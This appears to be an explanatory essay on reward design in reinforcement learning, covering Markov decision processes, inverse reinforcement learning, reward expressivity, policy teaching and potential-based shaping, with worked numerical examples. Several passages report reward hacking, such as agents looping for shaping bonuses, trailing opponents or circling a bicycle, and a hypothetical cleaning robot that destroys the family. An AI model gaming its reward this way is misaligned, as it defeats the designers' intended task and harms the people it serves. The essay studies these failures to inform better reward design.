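# Reward design when the optimal policy is unknown

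## What a reward function specifies, and what its designer must know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and in most applications a person writes it by hand. Programs that learned this way have beaten champions at the board game Go and the racing game Gran Turismo.

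Most reinforcement learning research takes the reward function as given and asks how to collect more reward with less data. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) separates this from the problem of where the reward comes from, which he thinks is most pressing for problems "that we do not know how to solve ourselves". A sceptic would say that reward design must fail on exactly those problems, because a reward can favour a particular solution only if its designer already knew the solution and wrote the reward to match. Judging this claim requires a precise account of what a reward function fixes and what it leaves open.

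### The decision process and its solution

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The return is the discounted total of rewards from some moment on:

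$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. As Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, every finite process of this kind has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. It may have several, but they all share the same value functions, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and $V^*$ is the only solution of Bellman's optimality equation:

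$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \right]$$

The optimal value $V^*$ of a state is the highest expected sum, over all available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Anyone who knows $V^*$ and the transition probabilities can find an optimal policy by choosing the action that maximises this sum in each state.

Murphy illustrates this with a corridor small enough to solve by hand. It has three cells stacked vertically, with a dead end above cell 1 and the goal below cell 3. The agent can move up or down, and entering the dead end or the goal ends the episode. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

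With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can calculate the value of each move by working backwards from the goal. Moving down from cell 3 gives an immediate reward of 1. Moving down from cell 2 gives no immediate reward but leads to cell 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving down from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving up only delays the reward, except in cell 1, where it forfeits the reward.

| Cell | $Q^*$ of up | $Q^*$ of down | $V^*$ |
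|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal policy is to move down everywhere. To write this reward, the designer only had to recognise the goal; the route was then calculated. That route also depends on the discount. With $\gamma = 1$, moving up from cell 2 is worth exactly as much as moving down, because the agent can still reach the goal later for the same return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step has any value, so all actions in cells 1 and 2 are worth the same. Murphy therefore treats the discount as a design choice of the same kind as the reward.

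### From the intended task to the trained policy

The written reward and its optimal policy come between the task a designer intends and what a trained agent does, and something can go wrong at each step. The written reward is an attempt to capture the intended task. The optimal policy is whatever scores highest under that reward. It is mathematically determined, but the designer may never have worked it out. The trained policy is what the algorithm arrives at with limited time and data.

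*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the gap between the task and the written reward. A designer checks that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training situations they have in mind, but the same reward can lead to unwanted behaviour when the agent meets a new kind of terrain. The paper proposes that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for.

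The corridor shows how the optimal policy can diverge from the intended task. Suppose the designer wants to encourage early progress and adds a bonus $b$ for every move from cell 1 down to cell 2. An agent that walks straight to the goal from cell 1 now collects $b + 0.81$. But an agent in cell 2 can also step back up to cell 1 and earn the bonus again, which is worth at least 0.9 × ($b$ + 0.81), against 0.9 for carrying on down. Stepping back is better whenever $b$ exceeds 0.19. With a bonus of 0.18, the optimal policy still walks to the goal. With a bonus of 0.20, it moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, for a return of 0.20 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05, compared with 1.01 for the straight walk. The designer's intention is the same in both cases, and the difference in behaviour isn't apparent from looking at the two bonuses.

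Training may not find the optimal policy. An algorithm that reached the goal early and explored little afterwards could settle on the straight walk even with the bonus at 0.20, and nobody would notice the flaw in the reward until someone used a better algorithm. Good behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was right.

### Three questions inside the claim

The claim that a designer must already know the solution runs together three different things the designer might need to know.

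For many tasks, a designer can say what counts as success without knowing how to achieve it. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a suitcase lock can still tell when the lock opens. The reward for Go was zero on every move, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Mathewson points out that the programmers still had to decide which rules to use, because human rule sets differ on rare final positions and the programmers needed a version that a computer could score. That decision required knowledge of the rules, which a person can have without being able to play well.

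Other tasks lack such a test. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for these systems, observes that there is no perfect definition of driving, so designers instead use things they can measure, such as the absence of collisions. Sometimes the test exists but does not fit the formalism. In Murphy's example, an agent in the video game Minecraft has to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame may not show whether it has done so, and the reward then has to depend on a stretch of history.

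**Must the designer know the solution to guide the learner there in feasible time?** *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* compares a learner under a sparse reward, one given only for the result, to a student whose only graded work is the final exam. If a task requires twenty correct choices in a row between two options, and only the complete sequence earns a reward, a learner that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts. This difficulty is common, because Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that matches the true measure of success is often sparse.

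The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds rewards for apparent progress. The survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) traces the idea to animal training, and reserves "reward engineering" for a wider set of techniques that includes designing the whole function from scratch or having another algorithm design it. Shaping requires some knowledge of what a promising state looks like, which is more than recognising success and usually much less than knowing the solution. A novice hiker, for example, knows that the summit is uphill without knowing the route. The risk is that the agent pursues the added reward instead of the goal. In Murphy's example, a footballing agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. One form of shaping, built from a potential function, provably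 leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

**Must the designer know the solution to foresee what the reward will favour?** A parent who punishes a child for lying can punish only the lies the parent discovers, so the penalty is in practice for getting caught. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) uses this contrast between lying and getting caught lying to make the general point that a reward function can respond only to what it detects.

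A milder case occurred in the Gran Turismo project, whose designers rewarded progress around the track. According to Mathewson's account of their paper, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect the progress reward without risking a collision. The designers corrected this by adding a reward for overtaking. They had to watch what the first reward had produced, but they did not need to know how to drive a championship lap. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the written reward but does badly on the intended task.

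The sceptic's claim is strongest, though in an altered form, when applied to foresight. The designer of the 0.20 bonus knew the right route but did not know that a wrong one would earn more reward. Knowing a good solution does not reveal such routes, and in a large problem nobody can list all the alternatives.

### The positions people have taken

Daniel Dewey made a principle of this growing difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, a paper for *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The principle holds that reward design becomes both harder and more important as systems become more general. (Paul Christiano, in *Reward engineering*, took over Dewey's term for work that replaces a hard objective with a learned proxy.)

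Counting policies makes the first half of the principle plausible. The corridor has three cells and two actions, so it has eight deterministic policies, and a designer can check them all. With twenty states and four actions, there are about a trillion. This half of the principle describes a trend and is weaker than the sceptic's claim, because reward design can get steadily harder without ever requiring the designer to know the solution in advance.

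Byrnes expects that researchers will eventually build very capable agents by reinforcement learning, and he complains that a 300-page textbook on the subject will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He argues that such an agent, given the wrong reward, would not care whether people live or die, and that no one knows the right reward. He therefore calls for a research field of reward function design. His hope comes mainly from the human brain, which he thinks contains a reward function that leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. In the companion post *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as an existence proof that suitable rewards are possible. Both the danger and the hope rest on argument, and he acknowledges that his account of the brain as a reinforcement learner is controversial among neuroscientists.

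Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the board game Reversi from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Swapping the signs makes training produce an expert at losing, which is effectively a different game with its own strategy. He uses the example to show how much depends on a tiny piece of code, but it also shows that a person can specify expert play at a game without having studied it.

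Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, place far less weight on the choice of reward. They hypothesise that intelligence and associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward in some environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that was rewarded only for the result of the game and still discovered new opening sequences in Go. They also suggest that the exact reward may hardly matter. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected, in a world as rich as ours, might have to learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation.

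This only partly answers the sceptic. AlphaZero does show that a reward can lead to a solution its designers did not know, at least in a game with exact rules. The wider hypothesis is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take. It also concerns whether abilities appear, while a designer with a particular task in mind cares what they are used for. For example, few people who wanted some pebbles would have asked for the corporation that collects them.

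Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises this objection to another of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They expect it to learn to encourage children to make less mess. He replies that it could equally maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, pets and family. To prevent that, a person has to impose constraints beforehand and check them again whenever a new pet or child joins the household. He is right that the designer needs foresight, but his constraints are prohibitions, and someone can know that a robot must not harm a child without knowing how it should clean an oven.

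David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, have since repeated that one simple reward signal may be sufficient for broad intelligence. But they grant that pursuing it does not "on the surface" meet the requirements for an AI that users can steer towards whatever behaviour they want. Byrnes (2025), who quotes the passage in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers their treatment of the problem cursory and flawed.

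Researchers also disagree about whether the intended task can be expressed as a reward at all. Silver and colleagues hold that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. Glukhov objects that, except in trivial cases, an agent in the real world has several objectives, often in conflict, and that someone outside the agent probably has to settle the trade-offs. Byrnes leaves open whether any reward function would make a very capable agent care about human welfare. The view that every goal can be expressed as a reward is called the reward hypothesis. Its usual wording, from Sutton, is that all that we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. It differs from the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

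*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over outcomes, and a reward captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order. Such a reward on states and actions exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), and the fifth ties the effect of delay to the discount factor. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) build their objection on this result in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

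Abel and colleagues doubt that every goal worth having meets these conditions. Completeness requires that we can compare every pair of outcomes, including pairs that some philosophers consider incomparable, such as a gain in happiness and a gain in justice. Independence rules out certain common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues do not want to discard rewards, and they concede that "dogma" is a harsh word for a hypothesis that has served the field well. They ask designers to notice what they give up by expressing a goal as a reward, and to stay open to other ways of stating it.

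The difficulty with completeness is separate from the one the sceptic raises. A city that cannot decide how much delay for drivers is worth one fewer injured cyclist has no complete ordering from which to derive a reward for its traffic lights. Even if an engineer gave the city every possible signal plan and the full consequences of each, it would still have to decide how to weigh delays against injuries.

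## Proofs about rewards computed from a known policy

The sceptic's claim is literally true of at least one kind of reward. Suppose a designer already has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ that names one action for every state. The designer can pay the learner 1 whenever its action matches the target's, and 0 otherwise:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi^\dagger(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

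If the process never ends, the target is optimal. The reward at each step is at most 1, so no policy can have a return above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and the target gets exactly that return from every state. A policy that departs from the target after $t$ steps loses $\gamma^t$ and can never make up the loss, so no other policy is optimal.

The proof uses no facts about the environment, because this reward only restates the policy. To fill in the table of rewards, the designer has to look up $\pi^\dagger(s)$ in every state, and anyone with the table can recover the policy by finding the 1 in each row. Swapping the goal and the dead end in Murphy's corridor would make moving up optimal under a reward for reaching the goal, but the action-matching reward would still be 1 for moving down.

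The condition that the process never ends is easy to overlook. In the corridor, entering the goal ends the episode, so an agent in cell 3 that follows the target receives a total reward of 1. If it steps up to cell 2 instead, it can come back down for a reward of 1 and repeat this forever, which is worth 4.74 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal policy therefore moves back and forth between the two cells and never enters the goal. As with the 0.20 bonus, knowing the right route was not enough to reveal the loop. A reward of 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch fixes the problem, because following the target then gives a total of 0 and any departure gives less.

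### Which rewards make a given policy optimal

Action matching is one of infinitely many rewards that make a given policy optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem by trying to extract a reward function from observed behaviour (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

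Their basic result concerns rewards $R(s)$ that depend only on the state. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the target policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking some other action $a$ in every state. The target's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so they can differ only in where they lead. The target is therefore optimal exactly when its own action leads to at least as much expected value as any alternative:

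$$(P - P_a)(I - \gamma P)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative action } a$$

This is a list of linear inequalities in $R$, one for each state and alternative action. Computing their coefficients requires the complete target policy and the transition probabilities.

In a two-state example, an agent in state A or state B can stay or switch, and the target policy is to switch from A to B and then stay there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target's values are $V(B) = 10R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$. Both inequalities require $V(B) \ge V(A)$, which simplifies to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. A reward of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfies this, but so does 3 in A and 3.01 in B, or −5 in A and −4 in B. An agent that moves to B and stays there may therefore find B rewarding or only less bad than A. Because many rewards fit the same policy, even exact knowledge of an expert's policy does not identify the expert's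 reward, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities, because both sides of every comparison are then equal. This reward makes every policy optimal, so it is useless for teaching. To select a single reward, Ng and Russell maximise the difference in value between the target policy's action and the next best one, summed over the states, minus a penalty for large rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these criteria were chosen to get a unique answer.

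For some targets, no useful state reward exists. Suppose the target is to switch between A and B at every step. Switching is optimal in A only if $V(B) \ge V(A)$, and in B only if $V(A) \ge V(B)$. The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only when $R(A) = R(B)$, and then staying is just as good as switching. Komanduru and Honorio put such problems in a separate class, where non-zero rewards satisfy the conditions but none makes the target strictly better than the alternatives. (They also list a class in which no non-zero reward works, but it must be empty, since any constant reward makes all policies equally good.) A reward that depends on the action avoids this difficulty, because the designer can reward switching directly.

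With rewards on states and actions, the full set has an explicit form. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives it for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) for discounted ones. Choose any number $V(s)$ for each state, and any penalty $c(s,a) \ge 0$ for each action, with a penalty of zero for the target's own action. Then set

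$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') - c(s,a)$$

Under this reward, the target's value in each state is the chosen $V(s)$, and the value of any other action is lower by $c(s,a)$. The terms in $V$ have the form of potential-based shaping, so the reward depends on the target policy only through which actions have zero penalty. Action matching is the case in which $V$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere and every wrong action has a penalty of 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the set of suitable rewards as a cone, so adding two suitable rewards or multiplying one by a positive number gives another suitable reward.

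The ordinary goal reward for the corridor is also in this set. If the three cells have values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the penalties for moving up are 0.81, 0.171 and 0.19, the formula gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. Computing the reward this way requires the optimal policy and its values, but someone who only recognised the goal would write down the same numbers. The theorem establishes which rewards fit a policy, but not how a designer might arrive at one.

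### Tasks stated as sets and orderings of policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which a designer accepts several policies or cares how the bad ones rank. In its setup, a designer called Alice first decides what the task is, then looks for a reward that conveys it to a learner called Bob. The reward must be Markov, so it cannot depend on earlier history.

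They allow Alice to state her task in one of these forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy scores less;
- a partial ordering of policies, for example with reaching a goal above standing still, and standing still above walking into a fire;
- a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), such as a preference for reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps.

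They prove that some tasks of each form have no matching Markov reward. In one example, the agent must always move in the same direction on a grid, and any of the four directions is acceptable. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

An equivalent task is to drive consistently on one side of the road. Suppose a car alternates between two stretches of road whatever the driver does, and on each stretch the driver can keep left or right. Left on both is acceptable, and so is right on both, but mixing them is not. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) supplies the useful identity: a policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of its discounted number of visits multiplied by the reward. Here the visits to each stretch are fixed, so the return is simply a contribution from the first stretch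 plus a contribution from the second. Write these as $x_L$ or $x_R$ and $y_L$ or $y_R$. If both consistent policies are to earn the best return $M$, then

$$(x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L) = (x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R) = 2M$$

The left side is the combined return of the two mixed policies. Their average return is $M$, so at least one of them earns at least $M$. For example, if keeping left contributes 6 on the first stretch and 4 on the second, and keeping right contributes 5 on each, both consistent policies earn 10, but keeping left on the first stretch and right on the second earns 11.

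Alice can name every acceptable policy for this task, but she still cannot write the reward. She could give up one of the two solutions and reward only keeping left, or she could add the previous side of the road to the state so that the reward can depend on it. Relaxing the requirement that acceptable policies score equally can also help. If three of the four policies are acceptable, for example, giving those three equal scores forces the fourth to have the same score. Abel and colleagues show that Alice can avoid this by letting the acceptable policies differ slightly in score, as long as each scores higher than the bad one.

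When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The method computes the discounted visits that each acceptable policy makes, then does the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action in a single state. With twenty states and four actions, there are about a trillion policies, but each has only 60 such neighbours. Checking the fringe is enough because a policy that no single change can improve is already optimal.

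Since returns are linear in the reward, the requirements form a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. The constraints are that all acceptable policies have equal returns and that each neighbour's return is lower by at least $\epsilon$. The objective is to make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the solution is a reward for the task. Otherwise, no such reward exists. The efficiency depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with a finite set of permitted values is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

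The construction also requires the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. When such a reward exists, Alice can give it, but she has to know which environments they are.

In one experiment, Abel and colleagues compared a computed reward with an ordinary goal reward on a small grid containing a fire. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, both moved the agent at right angles to it and relied on random slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, found one of these policies faster with the computed reward, and never completely matched them with the ordinary reward. Abel and colleagues expected the advantage in speed, "given the amount of knowledge contained in" the set of policies. The comparison therefore measures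 the benefit of giving a learner information that the designer already had. It doesn't measure how well a designer without that information would do.

### Steering a learner into an admissible set

When there are too many acceptable policies to list, a designer can instead list the acceptable actions in each state. If two of the four actions are acceptable in each of twenty states, this short list describes about a million policies, and the designer doesn't have to consider any of them individually.

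*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) starts from such a list and from an existing reward that measures performance. The designer may change this reward, but incurs a penalty equal to the square root of the sum of squared changes to the reward table. Every policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal under the new reward must be admissible, meaning that it takes only allowed actions in the states it visits. The designer also wants the learner to do well under the old reward, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much this performance counts relative to the penalty.

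The problem is easy when actions don't affect what happens next, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose there is one state, in which a forbidden action has reward 10, two allowed actions have rewards 6 and 2, and the required margin is 1. The smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the forbidden action's reward to 7.5 and raises the better allowed action's to 8.5, a distance of about 3.54. Changing only one of these two rewards would require a distance of 5.

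In general, however, an action also determines which states come next, and therefore which rewards need changing. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is then NP-hard, even when performance under the old reward does not count. Approximating it to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs is also hard. Their proof uses the Exact-3-Set-Cover problem, which asks whether some of a given collection of three-element sets cover every item exactly once. An efficient algorithm can find approximately the smallest change that forces one given policy. The general problem is harder because the designer has not said which policy to aim for, and there are exponentially many admissible ones.

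The computation is hard because it requires changing the reward as little as possible. Knowing the target policy makes it much easier, which seems to support the sceptic, but a designer who accepts large changes can avoid the difficulty without knowing the target. The designer can subtract a very large penalty from the reward for every forbidden action and leave the rest of the reward alone. The best policy under the new reward is then the best admissible policy under the old one. The size of the changes matters when they are payments to a person, or when an attacker wants to tamper with a reward unnoticed. It usually matters much less to a programmer writing numbers into a simulator.

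Banihashem and colleagues handle the hard case by searching over admissible policies and rewards together. Their local search algorithm chooses the policy to teach, and the designer supplies only the environment, the old reward and the allowed actions.

### Rewards that teach a known policy quickly

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but take very different amounts of time to learn from. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) fix a target policy and call a reward correct if the target is its optimal policy. On a small textbook grid with a goal and a patch of lava, they generated about 10 million random rewards, each assigning every state a number between −1 and 1. About 5,000 (0.05%) were correct. They trained Q-learning on each correct reward for 10,000 steps and counted how often its preferred action matched the target's. The counts varied widely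 between rewards.

They trace the variation to two properties, the action gap and the "subjective discount". The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and estimation errors can easily hide a small gap. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor for which the reward favours the target at that discount and at every higher one up to the real discount. When it is low, the learner can find the right action without looking far ahead. Their linear program requires the target's action to win by a margin in every state, at both the real discount and a lower one, and maximises that margin.

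On the grid, the textbook's hand-written reward is −0.04 for each step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The program's values were about −0.02, +0.61 and −1, and they gave a modest improvement. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's preference matched the target 88,364 times on average with the program's reward, compared with 83,666 with the textbook's.

The differences were greater on a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end. With a reward of 1 only at the goal, the action gap was 0.0024. A penalty of 1 for each step raised the gap about twentyfold, to 0.0485, and sped up learning. Sowerby and colleagues also placed subgoals every three states. Learning was slower than with no subgoals when each subgoal had the same reward, but faster when the rewards increased towards the goal.

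The program needs the target policy as an input, but designers can follow some of the advice drawn from its results without knowing that policy. A designer who can recognise the goal can give the learner a negative reward for every step it takes to get there. To use increasing subgoal rewards, the designer must also know which intermediate states are closer to the goal.

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the reward as the learner improves. In each round a teacher looks at the learner's current policy and chooses the reward that should improve it most, subject to constraints such as keeping the reward simple enough for a person to interpret. The learner then updates its policy, and the next round begins. In its simplest form, the measure of informativeness that the teacher maximises is

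$$I(R) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[ d^T(s)\,\pi^L(a|s)\,\big(A^T(s,a) - \bar{A}^T(s)\big)\big(R(s,a) - \bar{R}(s)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over the states the learner currently visits and the actions it takes there. $d^T(s)$ is how often the target policy visits state $s$, and $\pi^L(a|s)$ is the learner's probability of choosing $a$ there. The advantage $A^T(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the target, minus the value of following the target throughout. A bar marks the average over the learner's current choices. The measure is high when, in states that both policies visit, better-than-average actions get higher-than-average rewards.

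To compute this, the teacher must know the environment, the target policy and an underlying reward, among other inputs. The advantages come from the target policy's value function. Devidze's dissertation, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), describes the expert as "equipped with the optimal policy and the corresponding value function". But the target in this work is typically a near-optimal policy for the underlying reward, so the task has already been specified, and the teacher's knowledge only makes learning faster. The dissertation ends with a method that uses no expert, in which the agent designs additional rewards for itself during training, partly from exploration bonuses.

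### Describing acceptable behaviour without its best example

The theorems differ in how much of the solution they assume.

| Work | What the designer supplies | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | Transition probabilities and the complete target policy | State rewards that make the target optimal |
| Abel and colleagues | The environment, and a set or ordering of policies or trajectories | A Markov reward, or proof that none exists |
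| Banihashem and colleagues | The environment, an existing reward and the allowed actions | A low-cost change that keeps the learner within the allowed actions |
| Sowerby and colleagues | The environment and the target policy | A reward from which the target is easy to learn |
| Devidze and colleagues | The environment, an underlying reward and the target policy | A new reward for each stage of learning |

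Reward design does not always require a target policy, since a designer can write a correct reward for the corridor without one. The researchers in the table assumed a target because they were studying which rewards fit it or teach it quickly.

If a reward has only one optimal policy, the reward and the transition probabilities together determine that policy. The sceptic could therefore reply that the solution is still hidden in the designer's knowledge, but a designer can know the reward and the probabilities without knowing the policy they determine. Similarly, "the two prime factors of 8,051" picks out exactly two numbers, but most people who read the phrase could not name them.

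Constraints also let a designer describe policies indirectly. Suppose the designer in the twenty-state example forbids every move that could damage something. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for forbidden ones makes all the million or so admissible policies optimal. The designer has specified the whole set without knowing which policy in it is best. But all these policies earn the same reward, so an agent that moves in circles forever scores as well as one that does something useful.

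Adding a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, separates them. If the penalty for a forbidden action is greater than 1, the agent never does better by breaking a rule, because it can gain at most 1 afterwards and could have avoided any loss by staying within the rules. If moves have deterministic outcomes, the optimal policy is then the shortest route to the goal that breaks no rules. The designer has to know the goal and the prohibitions but not the route, which the learner finds.

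If the designer forgets to prohibit a move that can break a window, the shortest route may well include that move. Some acceptable sets also cannot be written as a list of allowed actions. In the example with two stretches of road, left and right are each allowed on both stretches, but the rule restricts how they can be combined. A designer can describe that set in one sentence, but a reward can capture it only if the state includes more information.

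### The parallel with mechanism design

Mechanism design is the field of economics that studies how to write rules that lead people to a desired outcome through their own choices. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, groups it with other ways in which a party who controls part of an interaction can influence the rest. Mechanism design does this "through writing the payoff rules". It is directly linked to policy teaching. Banihashem and colleagues trace their problem to work by Zhang and Parkes in 2008 on a principal who offers incentives to change an agent's policy.

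A seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most, but does not know what anyone would pay. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people value the painting at 100, 80 and 70. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so none of them can do better than bidding their true value. The first bidder wins and pays 80, so the seller's rules select the right buyer even though the seller did not know who that was.

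The seller is like a designer who can recognise success but does not know the solution. Garrido-Merchán warns that formal similarity is not enough to transfer results from one field to the other. Bidders have their own wishes and private information, while a learner usually has no goal except the reward it receives. The auction also has a proof that covers every possible set of valuations, but the designer of a large reinforcement learning task can rarely prove what the reward will favour.

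Even the auction's proof assumes that the bidders act separately. If the first bidder secretly pays the second to stay away, the painting still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller receives 70 instead of 80.

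## Proofs about rewards that guide learning

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task. At each moment the agent received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. After about 500 falls on average, it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

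Randløv argues that a program can learn tasks that no human knows how to solve, since the trainer only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid.

Riding to the goal was harder, because an agent that has only learned to stay upright will rarely reach a distant goal by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It was rewarded for the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and not penalised for the other half. If the reward had been one point per metre of approach, a circle with a radius of 30 metres would have earned 60 points per lap.

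Randløv and Alstrøm could recognise the goal and knew which direction it was in, but they had not foreseen what else their reward would favour. The obvious fix is to penalise the agent for driving away from the goal, and the size of the penalty matters.

### A ring of four states

A small example adapted from Klassen's slides shows the problem and the repair. Four states form a ring, and the agent can move from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1. From state 4 it can also enter the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of -1, and rewards are not discounted. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the steps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4.

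The bonus makes circling better than finishing. A complete lap now earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. An agent that goes straight from state 1 to the goal earns 106, but one that keeps circling has earned 110 after 22 laps, and its total keeps growing.

Now suppose the designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds any change in potential to the agent's reward. States 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. The three forward steps still earn a bonus of 3 each, but the step from 4 back to 1 now brings a penalty of 9.

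| | Original reward | With the bonus | With the potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step from 1 to 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step from 4 to 1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Step from 4 to the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| One full lap | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Straight from 1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |

A lap loses 4, as it did before the designer changed anything. The agent still receives extra reward on the way to state 4, but it loses all of it when it returns to state 1 or finishes.

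### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let $R$ be the base reward, meaning the reward before shaping. For every move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

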